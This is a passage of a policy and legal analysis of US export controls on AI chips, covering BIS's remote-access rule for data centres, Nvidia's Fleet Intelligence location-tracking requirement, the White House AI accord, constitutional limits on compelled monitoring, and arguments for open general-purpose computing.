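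An operator must also consider the "for an entity" rule of 2023. BIS now reads it as covering a data centre if a restricted company remotely uses more than half of the data centre's computing power. This test has no minimum size. If a Chinese company rents all 100 H100s at a small site, it has access to only 1.6 million TPP, far below the new threshold, but BIS's reading would still require a licence for chips exported to serve that company. At a site with 10,000 H100s, a Chinese company renting 800 would use only 8% of the total, but the new threshold would apply.

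### Existing customers and shopping recommendations

Many data centres already had Chinese customers when the rule took effect. An operator that was providing computing power above the threshold must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. AnJie Broad stress that the operator needs to have the licence by then, so applying in February would be too late. An operator without a licence must reduce the service or risk "future export restrictions". Chips already in transit on 19 November have a separate 30-day grace period.

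BIS made an exception for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products, services or content. A Chinese online retailer can use any amount of computing power abroad to decide which shoes to show customers, if that is the only use. The exception doesn't cover a system that generates text or images, or one that includes a model that can. To use the exception, the supplier must send BIS the name of the restricted company, the TPP it receives and the evidence from the customer checks.

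The same chips can switch from running a shopping recommender to training a language model within a day, so the exception depends on whether the operator can tell which they are doing. Billing records would show how many chips the retailer rents, but not necessarily which program it runs. Recommenders also increasingly use generative models to interpret what shoppers type, and a retailer that added such a model would lose the exception.

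Katten also point out that BIS's explanation appears to let operators serving recommender systems continue for only 90 days before they need a licence, which conflicts with the exception. The binding text should prevail over the explanation, but a data centre with a large Chinese retailer as a customer would be wise to ask BIS before February.

### A customer that grows from 600 chips to 800

Take an invented operator in Japan. It has 2,000 H100s in Osaka and 1,000 in Tokyo, and links the sites so that they can share work. A Chinese company rents 600 of the chips in Osaka. Each has a TPP of 15,832:

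600 × 15,832 = about 9.5 million TPP

The company then asks for 200 more in Tokyo:

800 × 15,832 = about 12.7 million TPP

The company would have 800 of the operator's 3,000 chips, or 27%, so the test for a site's main user doesn't apply. This example assumes that the operator has no other restricted customers.

| | While the company rents 600 chips | When it asks for 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller of new servers | Obtains information on the operator's customer checks. Needs no licence under this control if it knows of no plan to exceed 12 million TPP, but must give the warning | Needs a licence for any further covered chips it sends to the two sites |
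| Data centre operator | Checks who owns its customers and whom they work for. Needs no licence | Needs a licence before it provides the extra 200 chips |
| Chinese company | Answers the operator's questions truthfully | The same, and waits for the operator's licence |
| Other customers | Answer the operator's questions truthfully | The same |

Before November 2026, the operator would probably have thought it could provide all 800 without asking BIS. If the company was already using them on 19 November, the February deadline applies.

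The seller may need a licence earlier than the table suggests. If the seller has read the Chinese company's contract, and that contract includes an option on 200 more chips next year, it may already know that the data centre "will provide" more than 12 million TPP.

The result also depends on the link between the sites. If Osaka and Tokyo didn't share work, the operator would not have to add Tokyo's 3.2 million TPP to the other 9.5 million. AnJie Broad explain that two data centres are linked only if they have a network connection, physical or digital, and can share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single unit. Common ownership isn't enough. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators with several sites consider whether to separate the chips that serve restricted companies.

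This makes technical sense if the concern is training, which needs fast links between chips. But BIS wants to control the running of advanced models too, and a company can do that at many unconnected sites. Suppose the Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators:

10 × 700 × 15,832 = about 111 million TPP

That is nine times the threshold, but each operator provides only 11.1 million and needs no licence under the new control. No operator would know about the other nine operators. BIS could learn the total only by collecting reports on large restricted customers from every data centre, including those below the threshold.

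A fixed threshold also becomes stricter as chips improve. National Law Review calculates that it takes 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips to exceed 12 million TPP, but only 223 B300s. Because TPP measures speed, the threshold doesn't account for how long chips are used, so a company could run 757 H100s continuously for a year and remain below it.

### Whether the rule adds up different customers

The example has one Chinese customer, but many data centres have several. Suppose five unrelated Chinese companies each rent 200 H100s at the same site. Each has access to 3.2 million TPP, and together they have 15.8 million. The operator needs a licence only if the rule adds the five customers' TPP together.

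BIS's explanation supports both readings. Its summary refers to data centres that supply "companies" headquartered in the listed countries, but its description of the new control refers to access for "an entity". The definition of aggregate TPP doesn't help much, because it covers the total for a group of chips without specifying whether the group belongs to one customer or all of them. AnJie Broad, who advise companies on the rule, conclude that the text doesn't settle the question. Katten describe the test in terms of a single restricted company and advise operators to track computing power for each customer group.

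Counting customers separately fits the aim of preventing large training runs, since five unrelated retailers with 200 chips each are unlikely to train a model together. Counting them together makes evasion harder, because one company could otherwise rent chips through five fronts that appear unrelated. It also fits the structure of the control better, since the threshold applies to what a data centre provides and the summary refers to "companies" in the plural.

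Until BIS clarifies this, an operator that wants to be safe should count all its restricted customers together. A large cloud provider with hundreds of small Chinese clients might then have to apply for a licence or turn some of them away, which could be expensive. BIS could instead count customers separately but combine any that share an owner, pay from the same account or work on the same model.

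### Five countries where most buyers need a licence

An exporter now needs a licence to send even one covered chip to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use it, because BIS considers the risk of diversion too high. The 12-million threshold therefore doesn't matter for ordinary sales to these countries. A university in Kuala Lumpur that wants a single server has to wait while its supplier applies. BIS will consider how well Malaysia enforces its own export controls and cooperates with US officials, neither of which the university can influence.

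The exception for American companies allows Amazon to receive chips in Singapore without a licence under this part of the rule. Amazon would still need a licence to provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies from there.

According to National Law Review, the exporter's monthly report to BIS must include the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any other end users, the product, its export classification and TPP, the quantity and the date. The report is due on the first business day of the following month, so an exporter that shipped on 30 November 2026 had until the next day to file.

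The reports will give BIS a fairly good record of where American companies take their chips in these five countries, but they will not show who rents the chips. An operator's own records would show this, but the rule doesn't require the operator to send those records to BIS every month.

The Commerce Department can add more countries to the five. Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies, but BIS's summary of the rule lists only the five. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with consequences such as import restrictions, so a government that wants to attract data centres has some reason to supervise them.

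### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS's power over exporters is the least controversial part of the rule. An exporter ships a physical product, and US export law has long let licence requirements depend on what the buyer will do with it. BIS's power over data centre operators is harder to establish, because an operator only gives customers access to a machine that stays in place. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing this access was a service outside its rules.

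BIS can argue that it is still regulating the chip. AnJie Broad explains that an in-country transfer under the export rules mainly means a change of end user or end use within a foreign country. That description does not require the chip to move. An operator that switches its chips from local customers to a Chinese company changes their use. BIS could then maintain that its old advice is still correct for cloud computing in general, and that the new rule concerns only the use of certain American chips.

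WilmerHale is doubtful, describing the rule as an apparent expansion of BIS's authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and noting that BIS had supported a bill to provide such authority. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities that the 2018 Act covers. The House of Representatives has passed the bill, but the Senate has not. Unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

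BIS's support for the bill is evidence that the agency doubts its existing authority, since an agency rarely asks Congress for a power it is sure it already has. But BIS could also have wanted the bill to avoid a lawsuit, or because the bill would cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States, whom the November rule can't reach.

BIS has a weaker case for applying its reading of the 2023 rule to past deals. It encourages companies that broke the rule under that reading to report themselves. The words "for an entity" can support that reading. But Wiley's lawyers say the earlier rules did not bar remote access, and the June 2026 guidance stated that genuine operators could keep using their chips. That reassurance applied only to operators complying with the rules, so it was of little use to anyone who didn't know how BIS interpreted them. Morrison Foerster call BIS's statements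 about past deals "contestable".

The February deadline has a similar problem. An operator that has served the same Chinese customer since 2024 isn't changing the use of its chips by continuing. WilmerHale note that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition such an operator would break without a licence. BIS's threat of future export restrictions may get around this problem, because BIS could deny the operator more American chips without proving a violation. For a data centre that needs new chips every year or two, this may be a more serious threat than a fine.

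A company has few ways to contest the rule, because the 2018 law blocks the usual route for challenging an agency. It can still argue that BIS exceeded its statutory powers, but courts apply a strict standard to such claims. FedEx argued that BIS couldn't hold it liable for carrying unlawful exports without proof that FedEx knew about them, and lost in a federal appeals court in 2022. A clear statute would be a much better basis for a duty that foreign companies must plan for years ahead. It would also make it harder for a later administration to change the policy by issuing new advice.

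### How far this is a duty on users

The rule regulates sellers and data centres, and most customers owe BIS nothing directly. A hospital in Osaka that rents 20 chips, for example, doesn't have to register, apply for a licence or report what it computes. A Chinese company doesn't need its own licence to rent chips either. AnJie Broad advise that buying computing power isn't in itself a violation, though a customer may be liable if it lies in the checks, hides the real user or helps someone avoid a licence. The rule also creates more occasions when a customer must not deceive a seller or data centre.

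The practical burden on customers is larger. Katten recommend that data centres require customers to state what they will use the chips for, ban resale to restricted companies, and reserve the right to audit or cut off a customer. The Osaka hospital may have to accept an audit clause because of a rule about Chinese AI companies.

Intermediaries face much closer examination. A Singapore company that trains models for clients may have to name those clients so the operator can check whether any are restricted. AnJie Broad suggest that operators ask who requested the training, who chooses the task and who will receive the finished model. These are reasonable questions to ask a company renting 1,000 chips, but the answers could reveal commercial secrets to a cloud provider that also sells AI models.

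Lenders may also start checking export compliance. Katten advises banks that finance data centres to examine it before lending and to treat a violation as a possible default. This would extend the checks to data centres that are not currently buying chips and so don't face the exporter's questions.

The burden would be easier to justify if it depended on how much computing power each customer used. BIS expects the checks to cover whether restricted persons own or control "any" customer, which seems to include a student who rents one chip for an afternoon. BIS could exempt customers that use no more than one eight-chip H100 server, or about 127,000 TPP, unless the operator has a specific reason for suspicion. A restricted company would then need 95 separate accounts at linked sites to exceed the threshold unnoticed. Training one model across those accounts would require the servers to exchange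 a lot of data, so the operator would have a good chance of noticing that the accounts were connected. Accounts that each ran a copy of a finished model would be much harder to link.

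## Choosing between law, voluntary measures and a company's own restrictions

The duties described so far come from statutes and BIS rules. A chip designer can impose similar duties through its contracts, and a government can ask companies for legally unenforceable promises. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, for example, was optional for customers when Nvidia announced it in December 2025, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia made it a condition for some cloud companies outside the United States.

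### How Fleet Intelligence went from optional to required

In December 2025 TRT World reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated a feature that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its messages to Nvidia's servers. Nvidia presented the software mainly as a way for data centre managers to save power and catch failing parts. Customers would choose whether to install the software, which could read data from the chips but not change their settings. This fitted Nvidia's position in August 2025 that nobody should require a chip to have a remote off switch, as reported in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that an operator with something to hide could decline to install it.

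Nvidia released the software to all its data centre customers in May 2026, free of charge. It works like this:

1. The customer installs a small program, the agent, on each server. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code, so the customer can check what it collects.
2. The agent sends readings on power, temperature, errors and use to a portal on Nvidia's servers, where the customer can see its chips grouped by site.
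3. Once a day, or on request, each chip signs a report on its own firmware. An Nvidia service compares the report with what a genuine, unaltered chip should produce and returns a pass or a fail.
4. The customer can download an inventory report, which Nvidia will sign digitally if asked.

The signed check in step 3 works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. An H100 can appear in the inventory, but without that proof of identity. The agent collects data only about machines, so it can't be used to determine whether the company renting them is Chinese.

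In November 2026 Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol before they could become official partners, which gives them preferred access to scarce chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which cites Bloomberg. Nvidia had also reportedly removed half of the Asian companies on its list of approved buyers and told cloud providers that customers outside China must take at least 51% of the computing they sell. The 51% term is stricter in one respect than BIS's 2023 rule, which BIS reads as applying when a single restricted company uses more than half of a data centre. A site with three Chinese customers using 20% each would breach Nvidia's term but pass BIS's test.

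Nvidia then announced on 30 November that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "non-US Neocloud providers", meaning foreign companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power. A foreign bank or university that buys chips for its own use apparently doesn't have to run it. Nvidia put the tool's coverage at over 100,000 data centre processors. Epoch AI's estimate for the whole world is equivalent to about 20 million H100s, so even if each covered processor were as powerful as four H100s, the share would be small:

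4 × 100,000 ÷ 20 million = 2%

The share of the chips most at risk may be higher, because much of the world's total sits in American companies' own data centres.

Nvidia has disclosed no procedure for enforcing the requirement and no penalty for customers that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. The obvious penalty is to stop selling to them. Nvidia's description of the requirement also gives no start date and doesn't mention chips already delivered.

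### Whether the condition is still voluntary

Nvidia made its announcement under heavy political pressure. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face three House committees the next day. The board had just reinstated him after a scandal involving an executive at Megaspeed, a chip customer. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling* calls the announcement a major shift for Huang, who had long lobbied for light restrictions on exports to China. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, cites a similar judgement from Bloomberg. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee posted in June, a senator had questioned Nvidia's public statements about diversion and listed prosecutions over $160 million of chips and $510 million of servers. The Chip Security Act was also days away from its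 last committee approval.

The condition is still legally voluntary for Nvidia, because no agency could fine the company for dropping it. Nvidia also had commercial reasons to act. If the Act passes, BIS will have to choose among several ways of checking chips, and it may prefer one that already runs on 100,000 chips to one that would cost Nvidia more.

A cloud company in Jakarta that needs Blackwell chips has little choice but to accept the condition. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server supplier with a base in Malaysia. Rudometkin called the new US export rules "another hurdle" for customers who had already passed background checks, but said his company would promise to install Nvidia's tool if that would help get sales approved.

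The pressure on Nvidia matters mainly because it affects how long the condition will last. Congress may lose interest in chip smuggling, or a new chief executive may decide that the tool is losing the company too many sales. Nvidia could then make the tool optional again without publishing a reason or asking for public comment. A law passed under the same pressure would stay in force until Congress repealed it.

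### Two earlier restrictions on gaming cards

Nvidia has twice restricted how people could use its consumer graphics cards, both times for commercial reasons and without any law requiring it.

At the end of 2017, Nvidia changed the licence for its gaming cards' driver, the software a computer needs to use the card. Under the new terms, the driver was "not licensed for datacenter deployment". Nvidia said it had not designed gaming cards to run day and night in crowded racks. The clause also protected its prices, since a $700 gaming card could do some of the work of a data centre card that cost several thousand dollars.

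The clause did not work well. Nvidia did not define "datacenter" and said it didn't intend to stop small-scale research. Hosting companies kept openly renting out servers with gaming cards, and O'Gara and colleagues observed that some customers wired the cards together in bulk to train AI. There is no well-known case of Nvidia suing over the clause. It probably had more effect on large, respectable companies, whose lawyers read licences and who wanted to stay on good terms with Nvidia. An owner who objected could keep the old driver under the old terms or argue in court that the new term was unfair, though few would have found a lawsuit worth the cost.

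The 2017 clause made an exception for blockchain processing, which includes cryptocurrency mining. By 2021 miners were buying so many gaming cards that players struggled to find them, so Nvidia began limiting mining. In February it released the RTX 3060, whose driver detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed. Ethereum was then the most popular currency to mine on graphics cards. In May Nvidia extended the limit to newly made versions of other cards, and it offered miners a separate line of products.

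This restriction was technical, so it didn't depend on anyone reading a licence, but it also failed within about 15 months. In March 2021 Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit on some machines. Mining software recovered part of the lost speed later that year and all of it by May 2022. Ethereum abandoned mining that September, so the limit no longer had a purpose. The limit may still have helped for a while, since a card that mined at half speed was less attractive to miners, but nobody knows how many more cards reached players as a result.

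Buyers had little reason to complain about Nvidia's mining limit because the company announced it before the sale and did not apply it to older cards. Miners who disliked the limit could also buy from AMD from the start. AMD said in March 2021 that it would not block mining, or any other kind of work, on its own cards.

Fleet Intelligence has a better chance of lasting than either of these. It doesn't have to recognise a particular kind of computing, which was the hard part of the mining limit, and Nvidia has continuing relationships with cloud companies that it never had with miners. But AMD can still sell AI chips without an equivalent condition.

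### The White House Accord

A government can also ask companies for a joint promise. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the most prominent current commitment that the US government has arranged without a law. The accord covers advanced AI models and not chips, but Nvidia signed it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the other signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now counts under SpaceX.

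Each company promised to monitor its models, to have an internal team check the monitoring, to bring in an outside auditor, and to have an independent committee of its board oversee the work. The text had no deadlines. On 3 December the White House published some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Date | What the companies have agreed to do |
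|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring minimum internal standards for the controls into force |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene the board committee for a compliance review |

Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by 31 December, but it will be much harder to judge the quality of the audit. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord neither appoints a common auditor nor prescribes a testing method, so a company could look for an undemanding auditor. The "minimum" standards are internal to each company, which could set them very low.

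Trump called the Accord morally binding and, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), described the approach as self-policing. A company that breaks its promise risks bad publicity and perhaps a stricter law later. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest owners of AI chips, are not among the six companies that joined. A similar accord on location checks would have the same gap if AMD stayed out.

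### The three forms side by side

The table compares the November 2026 rule on remote access, the Accord and Nvidia's condition. The remote access rule is the example of law because it is in force, while Congress has not yet passed the Chip Security Act.

| | Remote access rule | White House Accord | Fleet Intelligence condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Anyone who sells covered chips to foreign data centres, and the foreign operators that run them | The six companies that signed | Non-US neoclouds that buy from Nvidia |
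| Who can change it | BIS or Congress | The companies and the White House; any company can stop complying | Nvidia |
| What a breach costs | Fines, loss of access to US chips, prison in deliberate cases | Bad publicity, perhaps a stricter law | No announced penalty; probably loss of supply |
| Who sees the data | The seller and the operator; BIS when it asks or a report is due | The company, its auditor and its board committee | The customer, through a portal that Nvidia hosts; BIS at an audit |
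| What appeal an affected user has | An appeal within the Commerce Department against a refused licence, and very little in court | None | Whatever the contract and local law allow |

The cost of a breach differs most. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a civil penalty can reach $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more. For 1,000 chips at $40,000 each:

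2 × 1,000 × $40,000 = $80 million

Nvidia can only withhold future business, and the value of that depends on the customer. Take an invented cloud company that could make $10 million by secretly passing its chips to a Chinese buyer. It expects $50 million in profit from chips it hopes to buy from Nvidia over the next few years, and it thinks there is a 30% chance that Nvidia will find out and cut it off:

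0.3 × $50 million = $15 million

The expected loss is greater than the gain, so the company has good reason to stay honest. But a shell company that never meant to buy again loses nothing. The contract therefore works best on customers who plan to keep buying, and they were already less likely to be smugglers. Fines are also hard to collect from a shell company, but under criminal law the people behind it could at least face prosecution.

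Accounts differ on who sees the location data. TechRadar says Nvidia verifies chip locations during BIS inspections, while Nvidia says the tool lets customers verify them. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. But the portal runs on Nvidia's servers, so customers have to trust Nvidia not to look at their data, and Nvidia could change its terms.

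Customer control is an advantage in an optional tool but would weaken a compulsory one. According to Nvidia's *Settings* guide, customers can choose how long the service keeps data (365 days by default) and revoke the tokens that servers use to enrol. If a customer chose a very short period, an inspector could see where the chips are now but not where they were months earlier. Nvidia could address this by setting a minimum retention period in its contracts.

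An honest operator that the system wrongly flags would be slightly better off under the rule than under the contract. If BIS refuses a licence, the applicant can appeal to the official who runs the agency. That official is not an independent court, but the applicant can at least submit arguments and get a decision. A company that Nvidia removed from its list of approved buyers has no such route, because a supplier is generally free to choose its customers. It might try competition law, given how few alternatives to Nvidia exist. Van Loo warned about this kind of "unaccountable authority", which here affects whole companies in countries such as Thailand. Those companies' customers may never learn why their provider ran short of chips.

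### What a law can do that the others can't

A law can bind a competitor that refuses to cooperate. AMD's position in 2021 did no serious harm because the worst result was a shortage of gaming cards. But if a foreign cloud company can avoid a location check by buying another brand of AI chip, the designer that imposes the check loses the sale and the government gets no information. Nvidia seems to understand this. It supports legislation to give the remote access rule a firm basis in statute, and is applying the rule worldwide in the meantime. Once Nvidia has accepted the burden of a control, it has good reason to want AMD to bear it too.

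Nvidia's support also helps BIS for now, since lawyers doubt that the agency has authority over data centre operators. An operator in Osaka might successfully challenge BIS's authority and still be unable to buy chips, because Nvidia can refuse an order without statutory authority.

A law also adds public procedure. Because BIS had to publish the text of its November rule, lawyers found the conflict over recommender systems and the uncertainty about adding up several customers. They can ask BIS to fix both before 19 January. Outsiders can't do the same for Nvidia's 51% term, which became known through a news report, and they can't tell whether the 51% is measured in chips, hours or revenue.

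### Constitutional limits on compelled monitoring

The US Constitution restricts the government but mostly does not restrict private companies, so a law requiring monitoring could face constitutional objections that Nvidia's contracts do not.

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as individuals from unreasonable searches. In Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city law that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because a hotel had no chance to contest the demand before a neutral decision-maker. The Court allows looser rules for searches of "closely regulated" industries, but at the time of Patel it had recognised only four: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car junkyard. In 2019 a federal judge in New York blocked a city law that would have made Airbnb hand over data on its listings every month. A law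 that made American cloud companies send BIS monthly logs on all their customers would look rather similar.

A narrow law would be much easier to defend. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld rules that make banks report large cash transactions, and a list of serial numbers and countries reveals far less about anyone than a bank record does. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) recommends that on-chip checks collect only limited information, such as whether a training run exceeded a threshold, and leave out the training data. It would also allow snapshots of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Weights are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, so this part of the proposal would probably attract the strongest challenge.

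A law might also force a company to write software. Bernabei and colleagues compare this with a 2016 dispute in which the FBI wanted Apple's help to get into a terrorism suspect's iPhone. Apple argued that the law the FBI relied on, a general statute from 1789, didn't give courts the power to order this help. It also argued that an order to write code was compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. The FBI paid somebody else to break into the phone before the court could hear the case, so the constitutional question is still open. A modern statute that clearly required a location feature would remove Apple's first argument but not the second. The government could point to a 1994 law that requires telephone companies to build their networks so that police can tap them. Police normally still need a court order for each wiretap, and Congress could likewise require a location feature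 in chips but regulate its use separately.

A kill switch would also raise a problem under the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from depriving owners of property without due process or taking it without compensation. An owner whose chips stopped working by government order would have a stronger case than one whose chips only reported their location.

Most of these objections apply to controls inside the United States. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a foreign citizen's property abroad, and in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. A data centre owner in Kuala Lumpur would therefore get little protection from either amendment. This makes the export rules much safer from constitutional challenge than Plan A, which would place American data centres under inspection too.

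The Constitution can still apply to a company's own restrictions if the government pressed for them. In Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association (1989), federal rules allowed railways to test their workers for drugs in certain cases but did not require it. The Supreme Court still treated the tests as government searches, because the government had encouraged them, removed legal obstacles and reserved a right to see the results. It then upheld the tests as reasonable. If Nvidia extended its condition to American cloud companies after threats from Congress, and BIS used the results in its audits, those companies could make a similar argument. Political pressure alone would probably not be enough, but an agreement that gave BIS regular access to the data would make their case much stronger.

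### The case for voluntary measures

Nvidia acted faster than Congress. It took Fleet Intelligence from announcement to general release in about five months and made it a condition of business within a year. The Chip Security Act was introduced in May 2025, and its final rule may not arrive until December 2027.

The tool also fits the hardware. Nvidia built it on software it had used to run hundreds of thousands of its own processors, and two cloud companies, Lambda and IREN, tried it early and suggested changes. A government department that specified a location check from scratch would have neither advantage.

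Repairs are also quick. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* software had reached version 1.6 by August 2026, and its release notes record faults that would matter a great deal in an audit. The software reported duplicate serial numbers for some of the newest chips, which an inspector comparing the list with sales records could have mistaken for fraud. It also failed to send the initial data on a whole machine if it failed to detect a single chip. Nvidia fixed both faults in ordinary updates. If BIS had written the reporting method into a regulation, honest companies might have spent months explaining errors they hadn't caused.

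These are good reasons to let companies design the controls, but not to make the controls optional. The June version of the Chip Security Act lets Commerce accept different methods, so Nvidia could still repair its software every month. Regulation isn't always slow, either. BIS's remote access rule took effect three days after its release, although the speed probably contributed to its unclear drafting.

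A company that can easily fix its software can also easily weaken it. Customers could once create and rename the sites in their Fleet Intelligence inventory by hand. Nvidia removed that option in a minor update, and the agent now sets up the sites automatically, which makes the inventory harder to falsify. Nvidia could restore the option in another minor update without having to tell BIS.

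## Keeping general-purpose computers open

Nvidia's monitoring software doesn't restrict what customers run on their chips. An H100 is a general-purpose computer. It can train a chatbot, forecast the weather, test designs for a new drug, or run programs that nobody had thought of when Nvidia sold it. Nobody knows how to build a general-purpose computer that runs every program except a forbidden one, so a law against a particular use can work only if someone watches what users do or puts a control in the machine that its owner can't remove.

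### Doctorow's wheel

The best-known warning against restricting general-purpose computers is *The Coming War on General Computation*, a 2011 talk by the science-fiction writer Cory Doctorow. He says lawmakers judge a technical rule by whether it will work and how much else it will affect. A parliament would refuse to redesign the wheel to stop bank robbers escaping in cars, because nobody can make a wheel that works for everyone except robbers. It could ban hands-free phones in cars, because a car without one is still a car. Doctorow argues that a computer is like the wheel, because nobody can make one that runs every program except those lawmakers want to ban, but that lawmakers tend to think of a program as a feature they can remove, like the phone.

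A company that sells a computer as an "appliance", such as a games console, is therefore selling what he calls "a fully functional computer with spyware on it out of the box". His examples include Sony, which put hidden software on 6 million music CDs to stop computers from copying them, and Nintendo's 3DS console, which disabled itself if it detected that the owner had altered its firmware. He predicted that all attempts to control PCs would lead to software hidden from the owner, and that all attempts to control the internet would lead to surveillance and censorship. He considered copyright a minor dispute compared with those that would follow once people could use computers to retune radios or make gun parts.

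He also thought such controls would fail. When software companies put copy protection on floppy disks, an expert would work out how to remove it and publish the method, so that anyone could copy the disk. The protection then inconvenienced only honest buyers.

This part of the argument applies less well to AI chips. People can copy a cracked program for free, but cracking an H100's firmware doesn't give them another H100. A location check also avoids the problem with the wheel, because it doesn't have to recognise forbidden programs. Doctorow's objection to software that owners can't inspect or stop still applies, and is much stronger if the control limits what the chip may compute.

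### Zittrain's case for open machines

*The Generative Internet* (Zittrain, 2006) explains what society would lose if general-purpose computers were no longer open. It calls a technology "generative" if large, varied and uncoordinated groups of people can use it to produce changes that nobody planned. A generative technology makes hard jobs easier, adapts to many tasks, is easy to learn and is easy to obtain. Writing paper does well on all four criteria, while an aeroplane does well only on the first.

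The PC did well because its makers let buyers run software from anyone. Skype, for example, began in 2003 with $250,000 and offered free calls between PCs without needing permission from a telephone company or a computer maker. eBay bought it two years later for at least $2.5 billion.

Zittrain was particularly worried about automatic updates, because they let a manufacturer change a product after selling it. Apple once used an update to remove an iTunes feature that let people stream their music to others over the internet. When the Supreme Court ruled in 1984 on the film studios' lawsuit over Sony's home video recorders, it was hard to imagine a court taking the machines out of people's homes. Zittrain suggests that if Sony could have reprogrammed the recorders remotely, a court might have been very tempted to order it to do so.

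The legal scholar Randal Picker proposed turning this power into a duty, so that developers of software open to misuse would have to keep updating it to reduce that misuse. A continuing duty on chip designers would be similar. Zittrain objected that Picker's duty would be hard to apply to open-source software, which many people write together and no single company controls.

He accepted, though, that some limits on open computers were inevitable, and compared such a computer to a chemistry set, which becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. Where possible, he preferred to hold the person who did the harm responsible, even though this meant making internet users easier to identify. He considered the music industry's lawsuits against file sharers bad policy, but noted that they did little damage to the PC or the network. He also proposed that a company's liability should grow with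 its control over what customers can run. By that standard, Nvidia should bear more liability if it decides which programs can run on its chips than if it only sells them.

*Dr. Generative* (2010), a review of Zittrain's later book on the subject, tests the argument on his main good and bad examples, the Apple II computer and the iPhone. The iPhone fits the argument poorly, because outside developers have written an enormous number of programs for it even though Apple must approve every program in its store. A locked machine can support a lot of invention, but only for as long as the company that controls it allows.

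Few people can afford to buy an H100 to experiment with, but almost anyone can rent one for an hour and run a program they wrote themselves. For most people, keeping data-centre chips open means being able to rent one without having to explain why.

### What each approach takes away

A duty on manufacturers spares ordinary users the paperwork. A student who rents a chip with a location check may never know that the check exists. But somebody else controls firmware in the chip owner's machine, and a later update could limit what the chip may run. Jai Vipra, in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, warns of this "function creep" and compares it to facial recognition that police introduce to find missing children and soon use for mass surveillance.

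A legal duty on users leaves the machine open, so its owner can replace any of the software. But the owner has to register, report what the machine is doing or allow an inspection. Registration alone reveals fairly little, while monitoring threatens privacy and commercial secrets, as Sastry and colleagues warned.

The difference matters a great deal to people who write open-source drivers, the programs through which an operating system controls a chip. Volunteers wrote one called Nouveau for Nvidia's graphics cards. From 2014, new Nvidia cards accepted some firmware only if Nvidia had signed it, and Nvidia didn't give the volunteers signed firmware for managing power, so those cards stayed at their low startup speed under Nouveau. The volunteers took almost a decade to offer full speed on newer cards, and could do so only because Nvidia had moved power management into its own firmware, which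 Nouveau could use.

A location check would probably need signed firmware, because an owner who could rewrite the code might be able to make the chip report a false location. Publishing the source code would let outsiders check it for spyware, but owners still couldn't run an altered version. Lawmakers could ease this restriction by requiring the chip to report altered firmware instead of refusing to run it. An owner could then install different firmware and accept an inspection in place of the automatic check. A legal duty on users wouldn't restrict people who write drivers unless it required users to report through approved software.

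Second-hand buyers depend on how long the designer supports the control. Suppose a chip needs an update every three months to keep running, and the designer stops issuing updates after seven years. Someone who buys a five-year-old server gets two years of use, even if the hardware would last for ten. A check that only sends reports would do less harm, because the chip would keep working after support ended. If the law regulated users instead, the buyer would have to register the purchase, as used-car buyers do. This is reasonable for a server that costs $200,000 but hard to justify for a $500 graphics card.

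Universities run clusters that hundreds of people share. If the legal duty fell on users, a university would have to learn who is behind each project and what it is for, and both change every term. A check in the firmware barely affects a physicist who needs computing time, but it matters to a researcher who studies chip security, because finding a flaw in the check means trying to get around it. The June 2026 amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives would let BIS require reports of attempts to "disable, spoof, falsify" a security mechanism, and makes no exception for research. Doctorow describes copyright laws with a similar fault, which made it illegal to tell others how a program on one's own computer protected its secrets.

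For small companies, the main trouble is fixed costs. The earlier illustration of a $200 million location feature came to $50 a chip because it assumed 4 million chips. A start-up that sold 20,000 chips and managed to build a simpler check for $20 million would pay far more:

$20 million ÷ 20,000 = $1,000 a chip

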